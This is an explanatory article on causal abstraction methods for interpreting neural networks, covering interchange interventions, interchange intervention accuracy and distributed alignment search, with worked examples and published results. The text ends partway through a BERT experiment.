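# Methods and workflows for causal interpretability of neural networks

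## What does it mean to explain a neural network with a causal model?

Causal interpretability is an approach to explaining how artificial neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher writes a small causal model, in effect a short algorithm, that might account for what the network does. The researcher then states which parts of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm, changes values in both, and checks whether the changes have matching effects. Where they match, the algorithm describes the network at a higher level, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without describing individual molecules. The mathematics comes from causal inference, the study of the effects of interventions. Behind the approach is an older question from the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation.

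### Networks as chains of arithmetic

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and the units that hold them are called neurons. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so no programmer decides what a given neuron should do.

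Most language models are transformers. For each word or word fragment in the text, a transformer carries a vector of activations from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for each of the other positions and brings in a weighted mix of their information.

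*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) points out that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since its weights and activation functions account for every output. But a person who reads through these facts learns nothing about the principles at work. Although it is easy to think up a simple algorithm for many tasks, it is hard to say when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network and when it is only a plausible story.

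### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. If no variable directly or indirectly causes itself, we can run the model by fixing the inputs and applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. We write Run(M) for the list of values that results from running a model M.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes its main example from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and no if only one pair matches. For example, two triangles followed by two squares should get a yes, and so should a triangle and a square followed by another triangle and square. Psychologists have long used this task to test abstract thought because it requires judging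 a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown success.

The obvious algorithm has seven variables. Four inputs, A₁ to A₄, stand for the objects, which in the simplest version are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. All three comparisons are the same logical operation, XNOR.

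An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally computes it, and the rest of the model runs as usual. With the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so B₁ and B₂ are 0 and C is 1. If we intervene to set B₂ to 1, C becomes 0 because its rule now compares 0 with 1. A₃ and A₄ keep their values because an intervention can change other variables only if they depend on the one it sets.

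A neural network also fits this definition of a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and the rule for each is the weighted sum followed by the non-linear function. The network itself is the low-level model, and the proposed algorithm is a high-level model of the same system. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the view, developed by the philosopher James Woodward and others, that explaining something causally means finding what makes a difference to it, and so answering questions like "what if things had been otherwise?" On this view, the high-level model explains the network to the extent that it correctly answers such questions about the network's internals as well as its outputs.

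### When one model abstracts another

Some summaries of a system cannot serve as causal variables. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, illustrate this with total cholesterol. Medical researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but in some diet experiments a higher total made heart disease more likely, and in others less likely. The total combines LDL, which does harm, and HDL, which protects. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no well-defined effect on heart disease. Temperature, by contrast, can serve as a causal variable. A physicist who heats a gas can reason directly about temperature and pressure and reach the same result as someone who followed every molecule and worked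 out the temperature at the end.

To capture the difference, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation between two causal models. It needs two maps. The map τ (tau) translates states: it takes a full list of low-level values and returns a list of high-level values. The map ω (omega) translates interventions, and it must respect their order, so that fixing additional variables below never undoes something already fixed above. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

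τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ), where j = ω(i).

Lᵢ is the low-level model with intervention i in force, and Hⱼ is the high-level model with the translated intervention in force. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the condition as two routes to one place. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the state that results, or else translate the intervention first and run the high-level model. Both routes must end in the same high-level state. (Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions over states. The activations of an ordinary network follow from its input without any chance, so single states are enough.)

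Beckers and Halpern thought exact transformation was far too easy to satisfy, and their counterexamples are convincing. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while X₁ and X₂ are unrelated in another. The copying model permits only interventions that set X₁, and the unconnected model permits only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Every permitted intervention then produces matching states, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them. The problem is that ω pairs an intervention on one variable with an intervention on two, even though τ leaves every state unchanged. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω, so that nobody can choose the translation of interventions separately to make a bad match look good. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which they wrote with Frederick Eberhardt, keeps this stricter notion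 and again calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible".

Constructive abstraction, the strictest definition in their series, is the one researchers later applied to neural networks. It starts from an alignment, which sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, the alignment also includes a map π from the values in its group to a value of that variable. Together these maps determine τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment if the equation above holds for this τ and ω.

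Beckers and Halpern use an election example to show why interventions must respect the groups. Ninety-nine voters fall into three blocs of 33, and the high-level model contains only the number of yes votes in each bloc. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes corresponds to no high-level intervention, because the bloc's total still depends on the other 32 voters. An intervention that fixes all 33 votes in the bloc does correspond to one, because it sets the total.

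### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that the XNOR algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The network has four inputs x₁ to x₄, a first hidden layer h₁ to h₄, a second hidden layer g₁ to g₄, and one output y. In the weights below, each row belongs to a sending unit and each column to a receiving unit.

```
 inputs to h            h to g               g to y

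  1  -1   0   0         1  -1   1   0         1
 -1   1   0   0         1  -1   1   0         1
  0   0   1  -1        -1   1   0   1        -0.99
  0   0  -1   1        -1   1   0   1        -0.99
```

ReLU follows every step. Written out, the hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃). At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, and their sum is the gap between the first two inputs. Call that gap p, and call the gap between x₃ and x₄, which is h₃ + h₄, q. The g layer then holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

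y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The alignment matches each Aₖ with xₖ. It matches B₁ with {h₁, h₂} and sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂ and to 0 otherwise. It matches B₂ with {h₃, h₄} in the same way. It matches C with y and sets C to 1 if y is zero or less and to 0 if y is positive. The four g units are the leftover group.

The input (1, 0, 1, 1) has an unequal pair followed by an equal one. On this input, the network's hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), its g layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Since y is positive, C is 0. The algorithm gives B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0, which matches.

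On another input, (0, 0, 0, 1), the hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), y is again 0.01 and C is again 0. If we copy only h₁ and h₂ from this run into the run on (1, 0, 1, 1), which is called an interchange intervention, the hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), every g unit is 0, y is 0, and C flips to 1. In the algorithm, the same step copies B₁ = 1 from the run on (0, 0, 0, 1). B₂ is still 1, so C is 1, and the two models match again. Each input on its own gives "not alike", but the mixture gives "alike", so the copied units cannot simply have carried over the other run's answer, and instead carried the fact that its first pair was equal.

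When the inputs are 0 or 1, a researcher can check every case. Everything after the hidden layer depends on p and q, which can only be 0 or 1 no matter which intermediate values the researcher copies or which inputs they come from.

| p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | y | C from the network | B₁ | B₂ | C from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
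| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row depends on the minus signs in front of 0.99. With plus signs, two unequal pairs would produce 1.98, and the network would classify them as not alike. The larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* has the same form, with −(1 − ε) in place of −0.99. For inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| alone would be enough, but the 0.99 terms are needed when objects can be arbitrary numbers. If one pair differs by 3 and the other by 1, then |p − q| is 2, which would count as "not alike" even though both pairs are unequal. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the sum negative, so the network correctly classifies the pairs as alike.

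Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to a sequence of three simplifications. In this example, the first removes the g units, which have no counterpart in the algorithm. The second merges h₁ and h₂ into a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers. The third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "unequal", so the algorithm does not represent which object in a pair had the larger number. The network's hidden layer still contains that information, but nothing later in the computation depends on it.

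The maps in this example also have limits. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. If someone forces both to 1 while the second pair is equal, the rule "B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂" classifies the first pair as equal and gives C = 1. But the network adds the two units, gets a gap of 2, and produces y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so C is 0. The abstraction still holds because the map for B₁ is undefined at those values. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to values that the network reaches on some input, whereas Beckers and Halpern had required maps defined for every possible value. The looser version is more practical, but the explanation may not hold if someone forces the network into states it never enters by itself.

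Comparing internal variables can rule out an algorithm that a check of outputs cannot. For example, a rival algorithm could use one intermediate variable to compare A₁ with A₃ and another to compare A₂ with A₄, then compare the results to give its output. For inputs of 0 and 1, it gives the same answer as the original algorithm on all sixteen inputs, because both answers depend only on whether the number of 1s is even. But the rival is not an abstraction of this network if its intermediate variables are mapped to the hidden layers. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave every hidden unit at 0, so the hidden units cannot encode whether A₁ equals A₃, which is true for the first input and false for the second.

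Trained networks are seldom this simple, because they tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes. No simple grouping of neurons then corresponds to the variable. Researchers disagree about how much freedom the maps should have in such cases.

### From causal theory to neural networks

Researchers began to treat language models as causal systems in this way around 2020. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To find which components carried the effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would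 have had with "man". Much of the bias ran through a small part of the network. They proposed only a path from the input through some component to the output, not an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later described this as abstraction by a chain of three variables.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, did start from an algorithm. It judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single noun. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies that they are holding plants, but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. The algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". BERT, a transformer from Google, at first got 94.4% of the examples without "not"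 right and 2.2% of those with it. After further training on examples with "not", it got 90.0% right on such examples with nouns it had not met in that training. Geiger, Richardson and Potts considered this weak evidence that BERT had learned a general rule, because good performance on new cases does not formally imply any particular internal structure. They then intervened on BERT's activations and found that its behaviour under intervention matched the algorithm's on large subsets of the examples, though not on all of them.

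A year later, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the formal theory of constructive abstraction to state what such experiments test. They gave two reasons for choosing it. First, its groups of variables can be sets of neurons, so a vector of activations can stand for one high-level variable. Second, the high-level model can have far fewer connections than the network. In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, whereas in the XNOR algorithm B₁ does not depend on A₃.

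*Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to quantities that overlapping sets of neurons encode together, which the groups in Beckers and Halpern's definition cannot represent. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) recasts the earlier definitions in category theory, a general mathematics of structure-preserving maps. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, their next-strictest notion, strong abstraction, always amounts to grouping variables. Englberger and Dhami describe cases in which it does not, and connect them to neural networks in which concepts do not correspond to separate sets of neurons.

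### Why networks suit the method

The theory was developed for other fields, and in most of them its conditions are hard to test. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns what another drug would have done to the same patient at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually work around it by comparing averages over groups of people. Vig and colleagues note that the problem does not arise for a neural network. A researcher can run the same sentence through the network twice, with and without an intervention, and compare the outputs.

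Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast neural networks with the weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this access to having unlimited power to record from and alter a living brain. They add that many philosophers and cognitive scientists have doubted whether even that would bring us close to understanding thought. Full access lets researchers test an explanation, but they still have to come up with one and decide which neurons to match with which variables.

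Computing time also limits what can be checked. The objects in the larger hand-built equality network can be only three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. That already gives 531,441 ways to choose one input to run and two from which to copy the values for the two pairs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues could verify the abstraction for that network by computer. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model, let alone their combinations, so researchers have to test a sample.

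## What are the steps of a causal abstraction analysis?

Geiger, Harding and Icard knew which algorithm their small network ran because they had chosen its weights themselves. With a trained network, a researcher has to guess an algorithm and then test the guess. In their 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this into a procedure with three stages: state a hypothesis as a high-level model, search for an alignment, and verify the alignment by experiment. In practice, there are five steps:

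1. Write a high-level model that solves the task.
2. For each intermediate variable, choose candidate places in the network that might hold its value.
3. Build pairs of inputs, and use the high-level model to predict the output after a value is copied from one to the other.
4. Make the same swaps in the network.
5. Count how often the network's output matches the prediction.

### An example with addition

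Suppose a network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, each encoded as a vector, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. A high-level model of this algorithm has inputs X, Y and Z, intermediate variables S₁ = X + Y and W = Z, and an output S₂ = S₁ + W.

The inputs and the output are easy to match with parts of the network. S₁ and W could be anywhere in between, and each choice of locations for them is a separate hypothesis. Suppose the researcher guesses that a group of neurons, P, holds S₁.

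Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the map from activations to values by running both models on the same inputs, so the researcher does not have to work out how P encodes the sum. On (4, 5, 6), S₁ is 9, so the map assigns 9 to P's activations on that input. If another input produced the same activations in P but a different value of S₁, no consistent map would exist and the alignment would fail.

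Next, the researcher picks a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). The high-level model normally outputs 6 for the base and 15 for the source. If it runs on the base with S₁ set to 9, its value on the source, it adds 9 to the base's third number and outputs 12. To make the same change in the network, the researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at P, then runs it on the base, replaces the activations at P with the recorded ones, and runs the later layers. If the hypothesis is correct, the network will also output 12.

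There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs. If the prediction is correct for all of them, and the corresponding prediction is correct for W, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. The researcher then knows what P holds and how the later layers use it. P may still depend on the third number, but the later layers do not get the third number from P.

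### Interchange interventions and their score

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. As before, H is the high-level model and L the network. Let X be a high-level variable and P the place aligned with it. Write b for the base, s for the source, X(s) for the value of X when H runs on s, and P(s) for the activations at P when L runs on s. A pair is successful if

H[X ← X(s)](b) = L[P ← P(s)](b).

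The left side is the output of H on the base with X set to its source value. The right side is the output of L on the base with P set to its source activations.

Many researchers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, treat the two terms as synonyms. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, note that "activation patching" also covers cruder interventions, such as setting activations to zero or adding noise. An interchange intervention, by contrast, only gives a component activations that it produces on some input.

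Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successful pairs in a set D:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1{H[X ← X(s)](b) = L[P ← P(s)](b)},

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in D, and 1{…} is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is simply the share of inputs on which the two models agree. IIA compares only final outputs, so it is a looser test than the definition of constructive abstraction, which compares every high-level variable.

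### Choosing pairs that tell hypotheses apart

The example with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) is easy to follow, but it can't be used to tell which two numbers the network adds first. Each source number is 3 higher than the matching base number, so copying the sum of any two raises the total by 6. If the source is (4, 6, 9) instead, the predicted output depends on which two numbers are added first.

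| What P holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 13 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 16 |
| X + Z | 12 | 15 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

Mueller and colleagues design pairs in the same way for multiple-choice questions. Their high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D and the fourth is right, while the source labels its choices Q to T and the second is right. If the swapped part of the network holds the position, the model should answer B, the second label in the base. If it holds the answer letter, the model should answer R. If the source also used the labels A to D, both hypotheses would predict B.

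Even with such pairs, the answer-letter hypothesis will succeed close to the output. In the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the answer, so replacing all of it copies the source's answer. Because the answer letter is the model's output, a perfect score for it is not a discovery. When Mueller and colleagues swapped whole vectors in two open-weight models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, the best layer in each had an IIA of 100% for the answer letter. For the position, the best layer had 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama.

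We also learn little from a pair if the swap should leave the output unchanged. In the addition task, suppose the source for (1, 2, 3) is (2, 1, 7). Both have a partial sum of 3, so the predicted output is still 6, and even a place that plays no part in the computation would pass the test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair impactful if the intervention changes the high-level model's output. Pairs that are not impactful are still useful as controls. If P held the total of all three numbers, copying it from (2, 1, 7) would give 10 rather than 6, which would show that P holds more than the partial sum.

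For this reason, good test sets contain both kinds. One task in MIB tests facts about cities with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", and its high-level model has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts are about the variable that the researcher swaps, so the answer should change. The rest are about a different variable, so the answer should stay the same. A place with no effect fails on the first half, while the second half rules out places that carry everything about the city. Swapping whole vectors gave average scores of 45% to 53%, depending on the model and the variable.

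An IIA well above zero can therefore mean very little. Another MIB task, two-digit addition, has a high-level variable for the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source has nothing to carry, so after the swap the model should answer 32 instead of 42. But in about half of randomly chosen pairs, the base and source have the same carry, so the expected answer stays the same and a location with no effect passes. Mueller and colleagues judged the Gemma results to be at chance, although the average scores were around 30%.

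The choice of pairs affects the score so much that MIB fixes the source inputs for each base, so every method is tested on the same pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used MIB, describes the same rule.

### A test on logical inference

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the procedure on a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences in their dataset, MQNLI, follow a fixed template with slots for quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), adjectives, nouns, adverbs, verbs and negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", because the first implies that angry bakers eat no bread and the second implies that they all eat some.

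The labels come from an algorithm based on natural logic, a way of reasoning directly with sentences instead of translating them into formulas. This algorithm was the obvious candidate for a high-level model. It works up a tree, first comparing the words in matching slots of the two sentences, then combining the results into relations between phrases (for example, "odd idea" is narrower than "idea"), and finally into the relation between the whole sentences.

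The two networks were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. On the hardest version of the task, whose training set contains only the minimum needed to determine the answers, BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right and the LSTM 46.3%. Without its earlier training on a large amount of ordinary text, BERT reached only about 49%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also trained both networks on matching phrases taken from the sentences, labelled with their relation. Without these examples, BERT's score fell to 54.5%.

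**The hypotheses.** Each hypothesis covered one intermediate variable rather than the whole tree. It was a reduced high-level model that computed the relation for one pair of phrases and went directly from there to the answer. As a simplified example of a swap, suppose the base compares "some happy baker" with "no baker", which is a contradiction, and the first noun phrase is narrower than the second. The source compares "happy person" with "happy baker", so the first phrase is wider. Copying that relation into the base makes it equivalent to comparing "some baker" with "no happy baker". The first phrase no longer determines whether the second is true, so the answer should change from "contradiction" to "neutral".

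The search covered the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers and left out the last, where only one vector affects the answer. For the relation between the object noun phrases, it tested only the vectors above the four words involved (an adjective and a noun in each sentence) and above the markers that BERT adds to its input. With 14 variables, this still made 154 experiments of about 1.15 hours each, or about 177 hours in total. For each variable and vector, the search used 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs of them.

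To score the high-level model, they looked for the largest set of examples on which it is an exact abstraction of the network, since they didn't expect every pair to succeed. They treated each example as a point and connected two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. The set they wanted is the largest clique, meaning the largest group in which every point is connected to every other. Within a clique, the prediction holds for every pair, whichever example is the base and whichever is the source. They also required the clique to contain at least one impactful pair, to make sure the network uses the variable.

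An average success rate would not have shown this. Suppose half of all possible connections exist among 1,000 examples. If they are scattered at random, the largest clique has only about 15 members. If the examples instead form two groups of 500, with every connection inside the groups and none between them, the largest clique has 500. The success rates are practically the same, but only the second case has a large class of inputs on which the explanation holds without exception. (Researchers have since used cliques to find out where a partly correct hypothesis applies.)

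The variable for the object noun phrase did best. Its largest clique had 383 of the 1,000 examples, at the vector above the object's adjective in the first sentence, in BERT's fourth layer. On those examples, BERT combines the four words into a relation between the two noun phrases and uses it to reach its answer. In the LSTM, the largest clique for the same variable at any location had 7 examples.

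| Variable: relation between the two sentences' ... | Largest clique in BERT | Largest clique in the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried alternative models whose intermediate variable left out one or two of the four words or added a fifth, and all of them had smaller cliques. Leaving out both adjectives reduced the clique to 8.8%, which is good evidence that BERT uses adjectives here. But adding the subject noun of the first sentence gave a clique of 37.2%, only 11 examples smaller than the four-word model's, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two models.

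The study's evidence is too narrow to show that BERT runs the whole natural logic algorithm. Each variable had its own reduced model and its own clique, so the scores cannot be combined into evidence for the whole tree. Each score is also the highest among dozens of places, so chance may have inflated it. The rule about impactful pairs is lenient because a clique of any size needs only one, although the LSTM never scored above 2.5% under the same rule. The LSTM could not do the task, so the comparison does not show how the method would score a network that solved it in some other way. Still, the swaps were much more selective than probes (classifiers trained to read information from activations), which found the noun phrase relation in nearly every place.

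### What the researcher has to supply

The procedure needs an algorithm to test. MQNLI came with one because an algorithm had produced its labels, but nobody has a full algorithm for most of what language models do. In such cases, the high-level model can leave part of the computation unexplained. For multiple-choice school science questions, Mueller and colleagues used a lookup table to supply the position of the right answer and tested only the step from that position to the answer's letter. This makes the method usable on a realistic task, but it doesn't explain how the model determines which answer is right.

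The analyst also needs to know where corresponding words appear in different inputs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues padded their sentences with empty tokens so that every word had a fixed position and its counterpart in another sentence was easy to find. In ordinary text, the position of the relevant word varies, so MIB allows an alignment to depend on the input. The alignment can then refer to "the letter of the correct choice" wherever that letter appears.

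If a network cannot do the task, the researcher has little to explain. GPT-2 Small, a popular model for interpretability experiments, correctly answered 6% of MIB's simpler multiple-choice questions and none of its addition problems. Even with more capable models, Mueller and colleagues kept only examples in which the model answered both the base and source inputs correctly, so the resulting explanations don't cover the model's mistakes.

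Finally, the search has to be small enough to finish. One BERT vector contains 768 numbers, which have 2⁷⁶⁸ possible subsets, before counting other layers and positions. Both studies therefore searched a few hand-picked positions. If no place scores well, the algorithm may be wrong, or the search may have missed the variable. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the models had no variable for the carried 1 or encoded it in a form that the methods could not find. Swapping whole vectors or sets of neurons also cannot isolate a variable that shares its neurons with others, so researchers began to learn alignments from data.

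## How is a variable found when it is spread over many neurons?

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS separates variables that share neurons by describing the activations along new axes, which it learns from data.

### A network turned by 20 degrees

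Their example is a network that computes a logical AND. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input vector rotated by that angle. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". The output is 0.08 on the input (1, 1) and negative on the other three, so the network is right on all four inputs.

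In the high-level model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is "true" if both are true. Neither h₁ nor h₂ alone matches V₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting V₁ to its source value makes both variables true, so the high-level model outputs "true". In the network, setting h₁ to its source value changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". Swapping h₂ instead gives −0.86, which is also "false".

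The swap fails because h₁ also depends on x₂. V₁ is true for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), but h₁ is 0.94 when the source is (1, 0), and the swap gives the right answer, while h₁ is only 0.60 when the source is (1, 1). The pair above is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source that fails for V₁, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. A researcher who tested only a few pairs could easily miss the problem.

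We can instead turn the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping. The new coordinates are y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1). Turning the vector forward again gives hidden units of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true". The swap works for all other pairs too. The rotation leaves the network unchanged but gives V₁ its own coordinate, y₁.

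### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right angle in a trained network, and the vector may have thousands of coordinates instead of two. DAS finds a rotation by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks: it calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all of them to reduce it. The researcher first chooses a place P in the network (usually one layer at one position in the text) and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable X may occupy. DAS then repeats these steps:

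1. Pick a base b and a source s. Run the high-level model on b with X set to its value on s, and note the output.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations P(b) and P(s).
3. Multiply both vectors by the rotation matrix R.
4. In the rotated base vector, replace the first k coordinates with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to get back to the network's own neurons, and run the later layers.
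6. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed.

Steps 3 to 5 replace the activations at P with

P* = R⁻¹( Proj₀(R·P(b)) + Proj₁(R·P(s)) ),

where Proj₁ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Proj₀ does the reverse. To align several variables at once, DAS gives each its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source. The blocks never overlap, although each may draw on every neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many ordinary swaps of single neurons are the special case in which R leaves the vector unchanged.

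The quantity that DAS minimises is

Loss(R) = Σ CE( L[P ← P*](b), H[X ← X(s)](b) ),

where the sum runs over the training pairs. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it. If the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.9, the loss for that pair is 0.11, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. IIA itself would be useless for training because it changes only when an answer flips, so a small adjustment to R usually leaves it where it was.

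R must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. In principle, any invertible and differentiable function could replace R, and Geiger and colleagues suggest non-linear ones for variables that no flat subspace can capture. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm.

### First results: equality and entailment

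Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task from the hand-built network, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. This time they trained the networks, which had three hidden layers, and represented each object by a random vector. The networks reached 100% accuracy, even on objects that were not in the training data. The high-level model has one variable for each pair, and chance performance is 0.50. The DAS row below is for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable.

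| Interchange intervention accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Brute-force search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neuron-aligned match nearest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DAS scored 0.88 in layer 1 with only one dimension per variable, and 0.97 with two. In layer 3 it scored at chance, probably because the network has by then merged the two comparisons into its answer, so neither can be changed separately. An alternative high-level model whose only variable was the identity of the first object scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer.

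However, the baselines were weak. The brute-force search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, and the 0.73 in the last row suggests that it missed better choices. A full search was impractical, since Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every way of choosing 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. In a timing test, brute-force search over 32 groups took 31 seconds and DAS took 502 seconds.

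All these scores come from the pairs on which DAS learned the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. Scoring on the training pairs may not matter much for the equality networks, since a 16-by-16 rotation has only 256 entries and DAS had 640,000 training pairs. It matters more for the second experiment, on BERT, where the rotation had nearly 590,000 entries and DAS had at most 24,000 pairs.

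That experiment used the task from 2020 in which "holding flowers" implies "holding plants" and the word "not" reverses the implication. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT further until it made no mistakes on the task. Their high-level model had one variable for the relation between the two nouns and another for the presence of "not". They looked only at the vector for the marker at the start of the input, which BERT uses for classification. In layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions for each variable, while the closest neuron-aligned match scored 0.51.

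This result could mean that layer 9 contains the relation between the nouns, or that the subspace contains the nouns themselves and later layers compute the relation. Copying both nouns from the source would have the same effect on the answer as copying their relation, so IIA would be the same in both cases.

To separate them, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found. They trained it to find a subspace half the size that held only one of the nouns. For example, the base might compare "flowers" with "plants", and the source might have "roses" as its second noun. If the swap copies only that noun, BERT should compare "flowers" with "roses" and change its answer. A subspace that stored only the source's relation could not produce this result, because it would contain no information about roses.

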